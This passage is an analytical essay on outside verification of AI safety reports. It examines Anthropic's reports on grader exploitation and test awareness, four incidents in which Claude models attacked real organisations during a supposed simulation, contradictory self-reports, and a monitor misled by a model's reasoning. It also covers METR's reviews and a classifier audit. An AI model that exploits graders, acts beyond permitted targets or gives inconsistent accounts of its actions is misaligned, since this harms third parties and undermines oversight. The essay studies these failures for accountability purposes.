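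A report that cannot legally show example inputs can instead define each category in words and state how the classifier performs at several thresholds. An organisation that may lawfully hold the images could also draw a random sample of errors, sort them by likely cause, such as low resolution or heavy cropping, and publish only the counts. NCMEC could do this, but it helped to build the system it would be checking. A body with different data would be more independent. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the United Kingdom's Child Abuse Image Database and expect classifiers trained on it to perform differently from OpenAI's. Testing OpenAI's classifier on those images could show whether the gap between racial groups also appears outside NCMEC's collection.

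Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free, so they can measure its errors on their own traffic. If several published their results in a common format, the public would no longer depend on OpenAI's estimates.

### White-box results in Anthropic's system cards

Readers see so few examples from language models because there are too many transcripts, and rarely because showing them would be illegal. Anthropic's recent analyses of its models instead report how often signs that the model recognises a test appear in its activations. The rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.2 come from different situations and criteria, so they don't show that test awareness rose from one model to the next.

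The card for Opus 4.8, which came between them, covers whether the model reasons about the program that grades it. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the results. Anthropic had an older model, Opus 4.7, summarise the transcripts and look for worrying behaviour. In about 0.1% of these runs, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. It sometimes wrote that a task might be a trap.

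Anthropic then sampled training runs and converted the activations at some tokens into written descriptions. About 5% of the sampled runs showed signs that the model was aware of a grader. In some of these, neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In about 0.5% of the sampled runs, the signs suggested that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. The 5% figure may be too low because the researchers examined only a fraction of the tokens. The 0.5% figure is an average over a long stage of training, so it may not apply to the model that customers use.

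Anthropic also weakened the internal signals that it associated with being tested. The model became moderately more cooperative with misuse, more deceptive without being asked to deceive, and more likely to leave out important information. Its written reasoning also became less faithful. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that recognising a test may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. For comparison, the researchers suppressed internal patterns that had no known meaning. Suppressing one of these reduced the model's written remarks about being tested roughly as much as weakening the test-related signals did. Almost any disturbance to the model could therefore reduce such remarks, so a reduction isn't good evidence that the researchers had removed the model's awareness of the test.

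A published critique of the Opus 4.8 card argues, for three main reasons, that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods allow. The critique accepts that the card is thorough, and it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, signs of exploiting the grader were about five times as common in the model's activations as in its written reasoning (0.5% against 0.1%). The comparison is loose, because the higher figure varies with the prompt and includes cases that Anthropic considers benign. Either anyone who reads only the chain of thought misses most of the problem, or the internal signs are inaccurate and the tool meant to compensate for gaps in the chain of thought is unreliable too. Anthropic acknowledges that the chain of thought alone may not be enough to monitor the model's awareness of graders. It finds some reassurance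 in the fact that Opus 4.8 is bad at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning and so would struggle to hide things there on purpose, but the model could also leave reasoning out unintentionally.

The critique also argues that the card underestimates the effect of evaluation awareness. In a test by AISI, Opus 4.8 distinguished evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy when asked, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. If the model is more forthcoming when it recognises a test, its honesty scores partly reflect how it behaves under observation. Anthropic replied in the card that these tendencies hadn't visibly increased misaligned behaviour. That is a reasonable reading of the tests it ran, but it gives less assurance about situations unlike those tests, where a difference between tested and untested behaviour would mostly appear.

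The remaining objection is that the judges were too similar to the model they judged. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training runs and scored how well it followed Anthropic's written principles. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 with its refusals trained away conducted about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of bad transcripts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%, but if they make the same mistakes, both will miss 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher scores to text labelled as Claude's, and concluded that the effect was not large. That test can detect favouritism, but not mistakes the models share. Outside testers at AISI and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, provided some independent checks on a smaller set of scenarios.

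Later events give these objections more weight. Anthropic states in its September assessment that pre-release audits of its next powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the company later found.

### How Anthropic searched for incidents

In four incidents, the instructions told a Claude model that it was in a simulated security exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model took harmful actions against real organisations. The incidents involved Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6.

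Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents on 30 July, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. The search omitted some transcripts it should have included. Anthropic discovered this in August, while collecting material to share with METR, and found the fourth incident among the omitted transcripts, so the outside investigation improved the evidence before METR had published anything.

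Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and a Claude model reviewed these. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The size of the search doesn't show how accurate it was. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time, so this result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such cases. The scan would also miss harm that involves no internet access, such as an invoice agent cancelling payments inside a system it is allowed to use.

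The examples in the assessment are not typical runs, and Anthropic does not present them as typical. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs, and the researchers looked most closely at the one with the most aggressive actions. They published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check whether quotations from it are fair. The other incidents appear only as short excerpts, and outsiders mostly have to trust the researchers' selection.

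### Why the July explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation, citing how regularly the models described the internet as simulated in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based solely on what they wrote. It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

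Anthropic's new explanation of why the models went ahead has two parts. *Biased reasoning* means that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. *Recklessness* means that it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. The configuration error, which gave the models the opportunity, was still the immediate cause, and Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened without it.

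The July explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident especially badly. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. It carried on because it assumed that the organisation, whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's, was part of the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that it had no permission.

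The evidence of bias in Mythos 5 comes mainly from comparing its judgments during the incident with those of fresh copies of the model. The researchers showed each copy the output of one action from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, or 1% of those the researchers counted. In 72% it described the output as part of a simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

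Both figures are genuine, but the 79% comes from a direct question, while the 1% counts remarks the model made without being asked. Leaving out the cases where it said nothing barely changes the result, so those cases don't explain the gap. A better objection is that the original had an instruction saying there was no internet access, which the fresh copies lacked. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the original's reasonable trust in a false instruction. The 1% also probably refers to a smaller set than the transcript's 1,881 actions, since three cases would be only about 0.2% of those.

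The internal research model gave a less extreme result. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from its main period of doubt to be real, while the original had judged 31% real. The original spent a long time testing whether the internet was genuine, and some of what it found was ambiguous. When the researchers later pointed out the pattern, it admitted at least some bias in every response.

### Running the incidents again with different evidence

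Comparisons like these show how the models interpreted evidence, but not whether the interpretation affected what the models did. To test this, the researchers cut each transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it and had the model continue it many times.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the outside system was real | At one point it wrote that the system might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
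| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictional | It stopped in none of the runs, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was real | It still acted against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
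| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of runs, and almost always only read information |

These results help separate causes that the transcripts alone could not distinguish. Opus 4.7's behavior changed with evidence about permission, but hardly at all with evidence about whether the situation was real. Its percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each kind, in which case the difference between 69% and 67% would be a single run. The Mythos 5 result is more troubling, because stronger hints changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. If its stated belief in a simulation had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have made those actions less frequent.

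The table also gives a fairer picture of the internal research model than the original transcript passage alone, which makes the model look careful. In that passage, it recognised a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. When the researchers replayed the moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If its decisions tended to repeat, it could have continued for much longer. The researchers don't know which case is closer to the truth.

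A further experiment suggests why the models were slow to reconsider. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Its recent activity seems to have outweighed an instruction that it otherwise obeyed. The internal research model similarly had difficulty giving up. When the researchers offered it an explicit way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every run, soon after losing its original target.

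Reruns have their own weaknesses. The edited evidence may look artificial, and in longer reruns another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses. A model that continues a transcript also starts with the misconduct already in it. Language models graded most of the results, and people could read only some of them. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. This seems right, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

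### What the models said when asked, and what their activations added

The researchers also interrupted the transcripts with questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged in as many as 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. Later in the transcript this fell to nearly zero. Across the transcript, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when asked normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it gave a small probability of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Because its answers contradicted one another, some can't have been honest reports of what it believed, but the researchers can't tell which.

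Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation matched its activations, using natural language autoencoders and the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Mythos 5 wrote explicitly about a simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more common in the T-lens readings of these passages than in those of similar passages, at 11.6% of token positions against 8.2%. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state, and gives it little weight by itself. The 19% would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for passages where the model had no reason to suspect a simulation.

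The researchers looked for signs that the internal research model was rationalising, or making up reasons for something it would do anyway. They found such signs in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task, and in none of the answers where it chose to stop. The second group seems useful as a control if it is large enough. If it contained only the 15 answers left over from the same question, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signs even if rationalisation were equally common there. Anthropic also points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise what the model was writing at the time.

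The chain of thought also misled one of the company's monitors, a version of Opus 4.8 that reads transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. AISI similarly found that a GPT-6.2 Astra monitor missed more violations when it could read the full reasoning. But in the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. An auditor should judge each transcript both with and without the reasoning, because reading only one version would have missed one of these incidents.

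### What the 82% measures

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its rules and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. The figures for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. News reports about the incidents have mentioned the 82% figure, which is in the original report but comes from runs of this exercise, not from repeating the incident.

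An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, which probably raised all the rates. Nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. In every run with a severe action, Mythos 5 also wrote that either the whole environment or the people in it were fake, which was true in these runs. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the 82% figure, though Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking.

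The company also looked for the origin of the behaviour in training and found no single cause, but one decision probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on deliberately impossible tasks, with rewards for accepting failure. Employees preferred the version trained without these tasks because it was more pleasant to use, and the company released that one. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this type averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged 4.1.

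This admission is among the most useful parts of the assessment because it connects a fault in the model to a decision people made. Reruns can show that a model ignores certain evidence, but not why the developer produced such a model. The document also records its corrections, including a 10 September update that changed the number of neighbouring systems the internal research model gained access to from several to one.

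### METR's investigations and its access

In September, METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic says the agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026, so the September explanation still rests on Anthropic's own work.

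In August 2026, METR reported on a different case, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic likewise found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task they had been given. Both explanations describe agents narrowly pursuing a test, but the OpenAI case involved hundreds of agents, while each of Anthropic's runs involved only one. Anthropic's revised diagnosis also shows that an agent's written reasoning is not enough to establish its motives.

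Anthropic tried to reproduce a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its graders did so in 38% of runs. This gives some support to the idea that an interest in the scorer can lead to such attacks, at least in a simulation with easy opportunities.

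METR has also published two other reviews of Anthropic, which show how access and freedom to publish can conflict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the text of an internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. Readers got the reviewers' full opinion of the internal report, but no independent evidence about whether the report was right.

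METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, including interviews and data on unreleased models. It covers the speed of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* confirms that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents. This time, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to say that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying that the details would help others speed up.

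Commercial secrets and safety can justify some removals, but a company also has an interest in removing whatever embarrasses it, and readers can't tell which reason was behind a removal. METR's right to describe the gaps helps, since readers at least learn which conclusions they have to take on trust.

The three cases suggest what an outside checker needs for each kind of claim:

| Claim | What the checker needs |
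|---|---|
| The company found all the serious incidents | The full list of runs, including those the company excluded, and freedom to search them with other tools |
| The model did what the report describes | Complete transcripts, with the responses of outside systems |
| A particular belief or instruction caused the action | The same version of the model, with the ability to edit transcripts and run them again |
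| The activations contradict the model's words | The activations, the tools that read them, and comparison passages chosen by the checker |
| A training decision contributed | Training records, and staff who may speak freely |
| The classifier works equally well for all groups | Lawful access to test images, or an authorised body that runs the tests |

Publishing the Mythos 5 transcript meets the second of these needs for one incident. But it doesn't let readers repeat the experiments that changed Anthropic's mind, because those also require the model. Developers replace models every few months, so they would have to keep old versions available to investigators for as long as anyone might question the report.

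Giving everyone full access is neither possible nor desirable, because abuse images, personal data and instructions for attacking computer systems have to stay restricted. A workable arrangement would let a few qualified checkers see everything and give at least one of them a right to publish that the developer can't veto. Where evidence must stay secret, a regulator could read it unredacted, much as the EU's AI Office can read a full Model Report while the public gets a summary.
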